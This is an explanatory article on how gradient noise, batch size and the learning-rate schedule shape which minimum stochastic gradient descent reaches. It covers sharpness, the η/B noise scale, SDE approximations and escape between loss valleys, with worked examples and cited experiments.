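# How gradient noise and the learning-rate schedule determine which minimum SGD finds

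## What does it mean for a learning rate to select a minimum?

Researchers train almost all neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant such as Adam. A network's outputs depend on its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on a set of training examples. Computing the direction of every step from all the examples would take too much computation, so SGD uses a small random sample each time. The idea goes back to 1951 work by the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro.

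A large network usually has many weight settings that fit its training examples perfectly, and two such settings can differ widely in accuracy on new examples. Which setting a training run reaches depends on its initial weights and on the steps it takes from there. The learning rate, the batch size and any change in the learning rate during the run affect those steps, so each can affect which setting the run reaches.

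### The update and its vocabulary

Let w stand for the weights, ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on training example i, and L(w) for the average loss over all the examples. At step t, SGD draws a batch of B examples at random and computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ gₜ, where gₜ = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ), summed over the batch.

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, which is why the update has a minus sign. The factor ηₜ is the learning rate, or step size, and B is the batch size. If the batch contains every training example, the method becomes plain gradient descent, which has no randomness after the weights are initialized. With a smaller batch, gₜ differs from the full gradient ∇L(wₜ), and this difference is the gradient noise. The noise averages to zero over all the batches SGD could have drawn, but on any single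 step it moves the weights differently than the full gradient would. The learning rate multiplies all of gₜ, including the noise, so a higher rate also makes the random movements larger.

The gradient is zero at every minimum of the loss L, but minima can differ in curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature along one direction in weight space. A large eigenvalue means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the minimum, and a zero eigenvalue means that the loss is constant to second order along that direction. Sharpness is a single number that summarises this curvature. Some papers use the largest eigenvalue and others use the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. In a network with many weights, these two measures can rank minima differently. A flat minimum is one with low sharpness.

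The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on unseen data, usually test error minus training error. For weight settings that make no training errors, the gap is the test error.

### Schedules

A schedule is the rule that sets ηₜ at each step, and lowering the rate during training goes by the name of decay or annealing. These are the common schedules and their parts:

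- A constant schedule keeps one rate for the whole run.
- Step decay holds the rate fixed for long stretches and cuts it by a set factor at chosen moments; *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) uses a version with the peak rate for the first 80% of the run, a cut by a factor of √10 there, and another such cut at 90%.
- Cosine decay lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end.
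- Linear decay lowers it along a straight line.
- Warmup is an opening phase in which the rate climbs from zero to its peak, typically over the first 1–5% of steps in pre-training according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and it can precede any of the schedules above.
- Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) consists of a warmup, a long constant phase and a decay confined to the end, often the last 10–20% of steps.

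Cosine decay was the usual choice before large language models. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that large projects have since adopted WSD, partly because engineers can start the decay at any point in the constant phase and so don't have to fix the length of the run in advance.

### Why there are many minima to choose from

Modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples, often by orders of magnitude. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) illustrates how much freedom this gives them with an experiment that replaced the labels of a set of images with random ones. SGD, with its settings unchanged, still fitted the training set perfectly, although accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. A perfect fit therefore does not guarantee low test error. Yet the same kinds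 of network do well on new data when the labels are real, even without any explicit regulariser, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes in discussing that experiment.

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, described the set of weights that fit the training data perfectly. Suppose a network with P weights and one output trains on N examples with a squared-error loss. Fitting each example exactly imposes one equation on the weights, which generally removes one dimension from the space of possible settings, so N equations leave P − N dimensions. Cooper proved that, for a smooth activation function, the zero-loss set is a smooth surface of that dimension if it is not empty, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. At a typical point on the surface, the Hessian has N positive eigenvalues and P − N zeros, and the zeros correspond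 to directions along the surface. Cooper also showed that perfect fits exist for feedforward networks with smooth activations whose last hidden layer has at least N units.

Weights far outnumber equations even in small experiments. Wu, Ma and E, in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, trained a network with 898,510 weights on 1,000 images of clothing. If each image imposes ten equations, one for each category of clothing, Cooper's count leaves a surface of 888,510 dimensions. Every point on this surface has zero training loss, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

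Minima that fit the training data equally well can differ greatly in test accuracy. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. From a random start, plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy and 84.8% test accuracy. They then started SGD from the weights of a network trained on random labels. With the correct labels restored, it again reached 100% training accuracy but only 56.0% test accuracy. Relative to the size of the weights, SGD moved about 0.2 from this second start, compared with 0.95 from the random one.

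That experiment also shows that the learning rate is only one of several influences on which minimum SGD finds. Both runs followed the same schedule, which began at 0.1 and decayed in two steps, so an initial rate of 0.1 was not enough to undo the effect of a bad starting point. Data augmentation combined with an explicit penalty on large weights nearly undid it, bringing the two test accuracies to 94.7% and 94.2%. To isolate the effect of the learning rate, an experiment has to hold the other influences fixed.

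A learning rate "selects" a minimum by affecting which minima SGD can approach and settle in; SGD never compares one minimum with another. Wu and colleagues therefore ask which global minima a given algorithm can reach with given settings. Under squared error, parameters that fit every example exactly make each ∇ℓᵢ zero, so every batch gradient vanishes and SGD would stay there if it arrived precisely. If a high rate later decays, the run may hover at some level of loss without converging until the decay lets it settle. In that case, the high-rate phase determines the region of the minimum, and the decay determines where in that region the run ends.

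### A loss with two weights

A very small example makes most of this visible:

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, studied gradient descent on a family of factorisation problems, of which this is the simplest. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, interprets losses of this form as those of a two-layer linear network with a single neuron, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Here the network has one training example, with input 1 and target 1, so the loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. These minima form a one-dimensional curve, which agrees with Cooper's count of two weights minus one example.

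The Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 2w₁w₂ − 1 off the diagonal. On the curve, the off-diagonal entries equal 1, so the determinant is w₁²w₂² − 1 = 0. One eigenvalue is therefore zero, and the other equals the trace, w₁² + w₂², so the two measures of sharpness are equal at these minima.

| Minimum (w₁, w₂) | Sharpness, w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 |

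Minima with balanced weights are flat, and sharpness increases without limit as the weights become more unbalanced. Moving 0.1 in the steep direction from the minimum at (1, 1) raises the loss to about 0.01, while the same move from (10, 0.1) raises it to about 0.5.

Now run gradient descent on this loss. There is only one example, so there is no gradient noise, and any effect must come from the step size. A little algebra, which Gan uses in a convergence proof, shows that each step multiplies the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by exactly

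1 − η²(w₁w₂ − 1)².

When η is very small, this factor is so close to 1 that the imbalance hardly changes during the run, and the starting point alone determines which minimum on the curve the weights reach. Larger steps remove some of the imbalance. Starting from (3, 0), a learning rate of 0.01 leads to roughly (3.02, 0.33), where the sharpness is 9.2, while a rate of 0.2 leads to roughly (2.87, 0.35), where it is 8.4. The training loss goes to zero in both runs, but they reach different minima. The difference is modest because gradient descent could settle at either minimum with either rate. Much larger differences appear once the sharpness of a minimum exceeds 2/η, the stability threshold above which plain gradient descent cannot settle there.

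### Two claims that are easy to run together

Interest in this question comes largely from the puzzling observation that a small constant learning rate often fits the training data sooner than a high one, yet ends with worse test accuracy than a high rate that is later decayed. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019), a CIFAR-10 classifier that started at a rate of 0.01 did better than one that started at 0.1, on both training and held-out images, until the first decay at epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). After that decay, the classifier that started at 0.1 did better on held-out images. The initial rate can also be too high. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, found the best final results only for a narrow band of initial rates, slightly above the highest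 rate at which training still converges.

A popular explanation is that high learning rates lead to flat minima and that flat minima generalise better. This combines two claims. The selection claim is that runs which differ only in learning rate or schedule end at minima that differ systematically in some measurable property, such as sharpness. Researchers can test this without test data by training the same network at several rates until the training loss is close to zero and then measuring the property. The benefit claim is that the selected minima have lower test error because of that property. This is harder to establish because it requires comparing test errors and having some reason to think that the property caused the difference, rather than something else the learning rate changed.

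Implicit regularisation is a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the loss. For example, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes evidence that SGD at a small but finite learning rate behaves roughly as if the loss contained an extra penalty on large batch gradients, with a strength proportional to η. But "regularisation" suggests that the preferred solutions are better. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, object to this and call a bare preference an implicit bias. They use "implicit regularisation" only when someone has shown whether the preferred minima are better or worse than the rest.

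In the toy loss, selecting one minimum over another has no benefit. Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 gives the same network, which returns its input unchanged, so the minima at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make identical predictions on any test set even though the second is fifty times sharper.

A high learning rate can also select a worse minimum. Kamber and Parhi trained a linear recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a running state, to predict the next element. They made the network large enough that all its global minima gave the same predictions on sequences up to the training length and differed only on longer ones. Sufficiently high learning rates led gradient descent to relatively flat minima, where the network predicted longer sequences less accurately than at the minima reached with lower rates.

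A high learning rate can also improve test error without bringing SGD to a minimum. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) analyses a linear predictor whose inputs have one informative coordinate and many uninformative ones. In the simplest case, the predictor starts at zero and takes a single SGD step on a single example. If the informative coordinate has a squared size of 100 and the others have a combined squared size of 1,000, a rate of 1/1100 fits the example exactly but leaves a test error of 0.83, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. A rate ten times higher lowers the test error to 0.09 but raises the training error to 81, leaving the predictor far from a minimum of the training loss.

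## What is the noise scale, and what does it predict?

The two-weight example had no gradient noise, but training on small batches drawn from many examples does. The noise scale measures how far this noise moves the weights over a stretch of training. To a first approximation, it is proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size, so doubling the learning rate has the same effect as halving the batch size.

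### From one batch to a noise strength

Let C(w) be the covariance matrix of the gradient on one randomly chosen training example. It describes how widely the example gradients scatter around their mean, ∇L(w). A batch gradient is the average of B example gradients, so if the examples are drawn independently, the gradient noise has covariance C/B. If SGD instead draws the batch without replacement from N examples, the covariance is (1/B − 1/N)C, which is close to C/B for small batches and zero when the batch is the whole dataset.

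Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, used this to describe the whole course of training. A single step moves the weights by −η∇L plus a random part with covariance η²C/B. Now measure training time as the learning rate times the number of steps, so that one unit of time contains 1/η steps. Over that unit, the full-gradient parts add up to roughly −∇L whatever the value of η. The random parts are independent, so their covariances add up, to (1/η) × η²C/B = (η/B)C. If the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, the weights follow a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

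dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(η/B) C(w)^½ dW.

Here dW is an increment of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The learning rate η and the batch size B enter only through η/B, so two runs with the same ratio approximate the same random process, one more coarsely than the other. If the second run multiplies both η and B by eight, it takes one step for every eight of the first run and reads the same number of examples. The two loss curves should then coincide when plotted against epochs.

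This is the basis of the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by κ when the batch size is multiplied by κ. Goyal and colleagues had already used the rule in 2017 to train an image classifier on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.28 million photographs, in one hour. Hoffer and colleagues had proposed keeping η/√B constant instead, which preserves the size of the random part of a single step, whereas the linear rule preserves the random movement per epoch.

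### Hovering around a minimum

Close to a minimum w*, the loss is approximately quadratic, with Hessian H. Take one eigenvector of H, with eigenvalue λ, and let z be the displacement of the weights along it. The gradient pulls z back towards zero at rate λz while the noise pushes it around. Jastrzębski and colleagues assumed that the noise covariance C equals H, which gives the noise along this direction a strength of (η/B)λ. The mean of z² then changes at the rate

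−2λ E[z²] + (η/B)λ,

which is zero when E[z²] = η/(2B). The eigenvalue has cancelled. Steep directions receive more noise, but they also pull back harder, so the weights spread equally far in every direction, and their stationary covariance is η/(2B) times the identity matrix. Each direction adds ½λE[z²] to the loss, and the sum over all directions gives

mean excess loss = η/(4B) · Tr(H).

With η = 0.1 and B = 128, SGD would hover about 0.02 above a minimum whose Hessian has a trace of 100, and about 0.2 above one with a trace of 1,000. If two runs hover at the same loss, the one with the higher η/B must therefore be at the flatter minimum, as measured by the trace. This relates quantities at one minimum and doesn't explain how the weights would get from a sharp minimum to a flat one.

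The assumption about C matters here. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, with C = σ²I, then E[z²] would be ησ²/(2Bλ). Each direction would add ησ²/(4B) to the loss, so the hovering loss would not depend on sharpness.

### When the noise follows the curvature

A standard argument for C ≈ H applies when the loss is the negative log-probability −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Differentiating −ln p twice produces two terms, the outer product of the loss gradient with itself and −∇²p/p. If the labels follow the network's predicted probabilities, the second term averages to zero, because the probabilities of all possible labels sum to one and the second derivative of a constant is zero. The Hessian is then the average of the first term over the examples. This average is approximately the covariance C when the mean gradient is small compared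 with the individual gradients, which is usual late in training.

A network that has memorised its training set is a different case. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, point out that C vanishes at zero loss along with the example gradients, while the Hessian generally doesn't. With squared error it is easy to see what replaces the assumption. The gradient on an example is the network's error on it times the gradient of the network's output. If the size of the error is roughly unrelated to the output gradient, then

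C ≈ 2L · G,

where G is the average of the output gradients multiplied by themselves, and G equals H at a perfect fit. The noise thus has the shape of the Hessian but a magnitude proportional to the loss.

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, measured how well this holds. In linear networks, random-feature models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, the similarity between the noise covariance and G stayed close to 1, the value for identical shapes, throughout training. They also computed a second factor, which accounts for the noise's magnitude as well and equals 1 when C = 2L·G exactly. For the convolutional network, it fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as they increased the network's size more than a hundredfold.

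So the alignment is well supported, but C = H gets the magnitude wrong for overparameterised networks, the case that makes selection interesting. As such a network fits its data, the noise shrinks towards zero, and SGD can settle at a minimum instead of fluctuating around it with an average excess loss of η/(4B)·Tr(H). C = H is more accurate where the loss stays above zero, as in the high-rate phase of a schedule or when the labels contain errors that the model can't memorise. For linear regression with label errors of variance σ², Ziyin and colleagues find a stationary covariance of ησ²/(2B) times the identity when η is small and B is large, which is the earlier result multiplied by σ².

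### Smith and Le's version

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a noise scale independently:

g = η(N/B − 1) ≈ ηN/B.

The factor N appears because the loss is summed over the training set rather than averaged. In the usual CIFAR-10 setting, with N = 50,000, B = 128 and η = 0.1, g is about 39. Either cutting the learning rate to 0.01 or increasing the batch size to 1,280 lowers g to 3.9.

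Most practical training adds momentum, which moves the weights along a decaying sum of past gradients. If each step keeps a fraction m of the previous sum, a gradient contributes η(1 + m + m² + …) = η/(1 − m) in total before it fades. The noise scale becomes

g ≈ ηN/(B(1 − m)),

so the common choice m = 0.9 raises it tenfold, to about 390 in the example.

Smith and Le gave the noise scale a Bayesian reading. In Bayesian model comparison, the evidence for a model is the probability it assigns to the data after averaging over all its possible weights. Near one minimum, the evidence is approximately

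exp(−[C₀ + ½ Σ ln(λᵢ/λ₀)]),

where C₀ is the summed loss at the minimum, including a penalty on large weights, λᵢ are the eigenvalues of its Hessian, and λ₀ is the strength of the penalty. Of two equally deep minima, the flatter has the higher evidence, since it fits the data without needing such precisely tuned weights. Rescaling the weights changes λᵢ and λ₀ together, so unlike raw sharpness the evidence does not depend on how one writes down the network.

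The link to SGD comes from an idealised process in which the noise has constant strength and is equal in all directions. At one particular strength, the weights would visit each minimum in proportion to its evidence. Smith and Le acknowledge that SGD's noise has neither property, so they argue by analogy that the gradient favours deep minima, the noise favours broad ones, and test accuracy should peak at an intermediate g. Jastrzębski and colleagues analysed the idealised case for two minima and found that more noise shifts the odds towards the broader one when the narrower one is deeper. If both are equally deep, η/B drops out of their expression and the odds depend only on the widths, which limits what the analogy can explain about a network whose minima all have zero loss.

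Smith and Le trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy did peak at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. It also grew with 1/(1 − m), and with N once the training set exceeded about 20,000 images. These results support g as the quantity to tune, but they don't show that sharpness caused the differences in accuracy, because Smith and Le did not measure the curvature of these networks. An explicit penalty on large weights also removed much of the accuracy difference between small and full batches.

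### Tests of the ratio

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 to test the prediction that η/B determines the course of training. A run with η = 0.001 and B = 128 had nearly the same learning curve as one with η = 0.005 and B = 640. The curves also matched when they compared cycling the learning rate between 0.001 and 0.005 at a fixed batch size of 128 with cycling the batch size between 128 and 640 at a fixed learning rate of 0.005. When they increased the batch size from 50, scaling the learning rate linearly with batch size reproduced the original curve more closely than scaling it with the square root of batch size.

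They also tested the selection claim directly by training four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, over a grid of learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. They kept the runs that reached about 100% training accuracy. Among these, runs with higher η/B tended to have a lower largest Hessian eigenvalue, a lower Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues) and better validation accuracy. Since all these networks fitted their training data, the differences in curvature are good evidence for selection. They don't show that lower curvature improved accuracy, because η/B could have done so in some other way.

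A similar pattern appeared when they replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with random ones. Among networks that had memorised at least 99.9% of the random labels, those trained with higher η/B classified clean validation images better, and the Hessian norm correlated with η/B at −0.58. In a comparison of tuned schedules for VGG11, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 11.0 when the learning rate cycled in discrete jumps, 9.0 when the batch size did, and 19.5 when the learning rate was constant. Test accuracies were 90.2%, 90.2% and 88.2%, respectively.

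If only the noise scale matters, increasing the batch size should work in place of decaying the learning rate. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. One schedule divided the learning rate by five at each of several set points. Another kept the rate constant and multiplied the batch size by five at the same points, and a hybrid increased the batch size once and then decayed the rate. Plotted by epoch, the three schedules had almost identical test-accuracy curves and almost identical training-loss curves, including the sudden drops in loss at the first two points.

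They then tried to reduce the number of updates further. The four schedules below all begin at g ≈ 390 and reduce it by a factor of five at each point. The batch stops growing at 5,120, about a tenth of the training set, and the learning rate then decays instead.

| Schedule | Initial η | Initial B | Momentum | Updates | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying rate | 0.1 | 128 | 0.9 | about 80,000 | 94.3% |
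| Growing batch | 0.1 | 128 | 0.9 | about 29,000 | 94.2% |
| Growing batch, higher rate | 0.5 | 640 | 0.9 | under 6,500 | 94.2% |
| Growing batch, higher rate and momentum | 0.5 | 3,200 | 0.98 | under 2,500 | 93.5% |

The last row shows a small but real drop in accuracy. Smith and colleagues suggest that the momentum sum changes too slowly, because it takes about B/(N(1 − m)) epochs to build up or for old gradients to fade from it. That is more than three epochs at the start of the last schedule and about a fortieth of an epoch in the first. On ImageNet, two runs with a decaying learning rate ended at 78.7% and 77.8% accuracy. Two runs that replaced the first decay with a tenfold increase in batch size ended at 78.1% and 76.8%, with fewer than half as many updates. The gap between the two methods is similar in size to the variation between repeated runs.

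This equivalence is weaker evidence about noise than it might seem, because a second argument leads to the same rule without mentioning noise. *AdaBatch* (2017) compares the updates directly. If the weights move little over β consecutive small-batch steps, those steps use nearly the same gradients as one step on the combined batch would, so their sum is close to one large-batch step with a rate β times higher. Keeping the rate fixed while enlarging the batch by a factor of β therefore acts like dividing the rate by β. Since either argument would lead us to expect matching curves, such curves can't by themselves confirm the SDE. More recently, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, predict from η/B that batch growth and rate decay also act alike in language models.

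### Where the approximation fails

The formal justification for the SDE covers only small learning rates. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that the SDE is a weak approximation of SGD, which means that averages of smooth functions of the weights agree more closely as η shrinks. But Ankirchner and Perko (2024) note that the equation without the noise term also has an error proportional to η in this limit. So this kind of proof can't establish that the SDE captures the effect of noise at the learning rates people use.

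At higher rates the steps become too coarse for the continuous picture. For one direction of the quadratic minimum, the exact calculation is short. Each step multiplies z by 1 − ηλ and adds noise of variance η²λ/B, so the stationary variance is

η / (B(2 − ηλ))

instead of η/(2B). When ηλ = 0.1 the two differ by 5%. When ηλ = 1 the true variance is twice the predicted one, and when ηλ = 1.9 it is twenty times as large. It becomes infinite at λ = 2/η, the stability threshold. The correction depends on η alone, so the linear scaling rule must fail eventually if η and B keep growing together. In the experiments of Smith and colleagues, with the batch growing in proportion, test accuracy began to fall once the initial rate passed about 0.4. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw the curves separate as they scaled up both settings, and the mismatch was greater with a smaller training set.

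Very large batches cause trouble for a related reason. The average squared length of an SGD step has a part from the noise and a part from the full gradient. In the continuous limit the second part vanishes, so the SDE can only be accurate if the noise part dominates. Multiplying the batch by κ divides the noise covariance by κ and leaves the full gradient as it was. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, turned this into a test for networks with normalisation layers, whose outputs don't change when the weights are rescaled. Let R be the trace of the noise covariance divided by the squared length of the full gradient, measured once a constant-rate run has levelled off. If

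κ > 2(1 + R),

then the original and the scaled-up run can't agree to within a factor of √2 on the size of the weights, the size of the gradient and the rescaled noise. With R = 3 at a batch of 128, for example, the rule would have to fail above a batch of 1,024. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the limits they predicted from single small-batch runs were close to the batch sizes at which test error actually rose.

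Li and colleagues also found a practical way to compare SGD with its SDE. Their algorithm, SVAG, divides the learning rate by a number l, takes l times as many steps, and combines the gradients of two batches with weights that leave the mean unchanged but multiply the noise covariance by l. With l = 1 it is ordinary SGD, and as l grows it provably approaches the SDE for the chosen η. For a 32-layer residual network at η = 0.8 and B = 128, validation accuracy followed nearly the same path for values of l from 1 to 32. At η = 6.4 and B = 1,024, which gives the same ratio η/B, SVAG settled on a different path from SGD's. So the SDE can describe SGD well at learning rates far above those covered by the earlier proofs, but only up to a limit that depends on the batch size.

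Small batches bring in another correction, because each batch has a curvature of its own that differs from the average. For regression with one weight and noisy labels, the exact result of Ziyin and colleagues reduces to a variance of

(ησ²/B) / (2 − ηa − 2ηa/B),

where a is the curvature. They blame the last kind of term for the failure of the scaling rule at small batches. In this formula, however, the last term depends only on η/B. It makes the weights fluctuate more than ησ²/(2B) would suggest, but it stays the same when η and B change in proportion, and only the middle term breaks the rule.

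The SDE also treats the noise as Gaussian, which averaging over a batch makes more accurate. Smith and Le found that a gradient component with a two-peaked distribution over single examples was already nearly Gaussian over batches of 30. To test whether the remaining difference matters, Li and colleagues replaced SGD's noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. On CIFAR-10 the two versions reached 89.4% and 89.3% test accuracy, while full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate reached 75.5%. In that setting, the covariance seems to account for nearly all of the noise's effect on test accuracy. Even Gaussian noise can occasionally move the weights very far when its strength depends on where the weights are. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien, 2024) proves that such heavy tails arise in SDE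 models of linear regression and relates them to the step size. Li and colleagues also construct a case with non-Gaussian noise in which the scaling rule holds at every learning rate even though SGD never comes close to its SDE.

Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, needs a different rule because it divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. When noise dominates, that estimate shrinks as 1/√B, so a larger batch lengthens the useful part of each step. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) models Adam with an SDE, under which the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. Smith and colleagues had replaced learning-rate decay under Adam with batch growth by the same factor, and test accuracy still matched. This suggests that final accuracy on CIFAR-10 is too insensitive to distinguish the two rules.

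Even when η/B governs training, more noise does not always help. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, kept batches small enough for the ratio to apply and trained image classifiers until the loss was exactly zero. In networks scaled so that their weights barely move during training, raising η/B at first made test error worse. They also found that the value of η/B at which noise starts to affect the trained network falls as a power law with the size of the training set. The measured exponents were between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the architecture and the training regime, whereas a fixed threshold in Smith and Le's g would require an exponent of 1.

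## How does noise move training between separate valleys?

Gradient noise keeps the weights moving around the bottom of a valley. If the noise is strong enough, it will occasionally carry them over the edge into a neighbouring valley. A training run could then pass through several valleys before it settles, and the learning rate and batch size would affect where it ends. The physicist Hendrik Kramers derived the standard formula for the escape time in 1940, for particles in chemical reactions.

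### The waiting time

Take a loss with one weight and a valley whose bottom has curvature λ. To leave the valley, the weight has to cross a hilltop that lies ΔL above the bottom and has curvature −μ. Suppose first that the noise is equally strong everywhere:

dw = −L′(w) dt + √(2D) dW.

The constant D corresponds to the temperature in Kramers' problem. While the weight stays in the valley, the probability of finding it at a given point is proportional to exp(−L/D). The hilltop is therefore less likely than the bottom by a factor of exp(−ΔL/D), and the average waiting time contains the inverse of this factor:

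τ ≈ 2π/√(λμ) · exp(ΔL/D).

The wait grows exponentially with height because the gradient pulls the weight back throughout the climb, so an escape takes a long run of random pushes in the same direction. Each extra D of height multiplies the wait by e, or about 2.7. Curvature has a much weaker effect. Making the bottom four times as sharp halves the wait.

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, replaced the constant D with SGD's curvature-aligned noise. They took its covariance to be H/B, which gives a noise strength of ηλ/(2B) at the bottom and ημ/(2B) at the hilltop. A fraction s of the climb takes place at the first strength and the rest at the second, so the mean waiting time becomes

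τ = (2π/μ) · exp[(2BΔL/η) · (s/λ + (1 − s)/μ)].

The curvature λ is now inside the exponential. If two valleys have equally high barriers, SGD leaves the sharper one sooner because the noise there is stronger. In a network with many weights, λ and μ are the curvatures along the escape direction. If there are several escape routes, their rates add.

### Two valleys in numbers

Suppose a sharp valley with λ = 20 and a flat one with λ = 10 are separated by a barrier 0.05 above both bottoms. Let μ = 10, s = ½ and B = 128. The formula gives τ in units of training time, so dividing by η gives the number of steps. In the long run, the weights spend time in each valley in proportion to its waiting time.

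| Learning rate | Steps to leave the sharp valley | Steps to leave the flat valley | Long-run share of time in the flat valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93,000 | 2.3 million | 96% |
| 0.05 | 2.7 billion | 1.6 trillion | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10⁵⁷ | almost 100% |

If the noise were equally strong in both valleys, the flat valley's share would be only 59% at any of these rates.

A lower learning rate increases the share of time SGD would spend in the flat valley in the long run, but it also slows movement between valleys so much that training ends before SGD reaches that long-run balance. At a rate of 0.1, SGD has a fair chance of leaving the sharp valley during an ordinary CIFAR-10 run of about 80,000 steps, but at 0.01 it would stay in whichever valley it entered first.

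The formula assumes that the loss is close to quadratic around the valley's bottom and the hilltop, that the weights have time to spread out inside the valley before they leave it, and that the noise is weak relative to the barrier. Xie and colleagues take this last condition to mean a ratio ΔL/D above about 6. Taking the covariance to be H/B also ignores that the noise fades near zero loss. The wait to escape becomes infinite there, so any hopping between valleys has to happen earlier in training.

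Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a ten-dimensional function with known valleys and on networks with ten hidden units, repeating each escape 100 times. The logarithm of the escape rate fell linearly with B and with 1/η, as predicted. It also fell linearly with the inverse of sharpness, which they varied by rescaling the weights. They didn't know where the networks' valleys were, so they counted an escape as soon as any weight had moved more than 0.05 from its starting value. A weight may move that far without the network crossing a barrier in the loss, so the network experiments are good evidence about how fast noise spreads the weights but much weaker evidence about barrier crossing.

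### Learning-rate decay as simulated annealing

Simulated annealing is an optimisation method that starts a random search at a high temperature, where the search crosses barriers easily, and then lowers the temperature slowly so that the search settles in a deep valley. Learning-rate decay looks similar. A high rate lets SGD move between valleys, and the decay then keeps it in one by making further escapes too slow.

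Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, worked this out for an SDE with noise of equal strength in all directions. They proved that the expected loss after training time t exceeds the global minimum by at most

ε(η) + C · exp(−r t),

where C depends on the learning rate and the starting point. The first term is the excess loss that remains however long the run continues, and it increases with η. The second is the part that disappears as the weights approach their long-run distribution. If the loss has at least two separate local minima, the rate r at which this happens is roughly proportional to exp(−2H/η) for small η, where H is the height of the critical barrier. With H = 0.05, r is about 10⁴³ times higher at η = 0.1 than at η = 0.001. For a strongly convex loss, which has a single valley, r does not depend on η at all.

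They illustrated the consequence with an idealised loss curve of this form. At a learning rate of 0.1, the curve levelled off after about 250 steps, while at 0.001 it took about 2.5 × 10⁴⁷. In a strongly convex problem, the same reduction in rate would require only about 100 times as many steps.

Decaying the learning rate avoids most of this wait. The long-run distribution at learning rate η is proportional to exp(−2L/η), so its peaks stay in the same places as η falls but become narrower. A high-rate phase therefore distributes the weights among the valleys in roughly the right proportions, and the low-rate phase mainly has to move them down towards the bottoms.

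Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, proved that decaying the learning rate can be exponentially faster than holding it constant. Their functions are sums of terms that each involve only a few coordinates, possibly after a rotation. At a constant rate, the excess loss adds up over all d coordinates, so ending within ε of the global minimum requires a rate of about ε/d. Azizian and colleagues had shown that the time to reach the global minimum grows exponentially with barrier height divided by the learning rate η, so at a rate of ε/d it grows exponentially with d. Ozgul and colleagues proved that if the rate starts at a value that does not shrink with d and decays slowly, SGD reaches the same accuracy with probability at least 2/3 in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. The proof assumes Gaussian noise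 and a technical condition relating SGD to its continuous version.

In simulations, Ozgul and colleagues started both methods near a wrong minimum. With a fixed learning rate, the number of steps grew roughly exponentially with d, but it grew much more slowly when the rate decayed. The same pattern appeared for a function with coupled coordinates, which the theorem doesn't cover.

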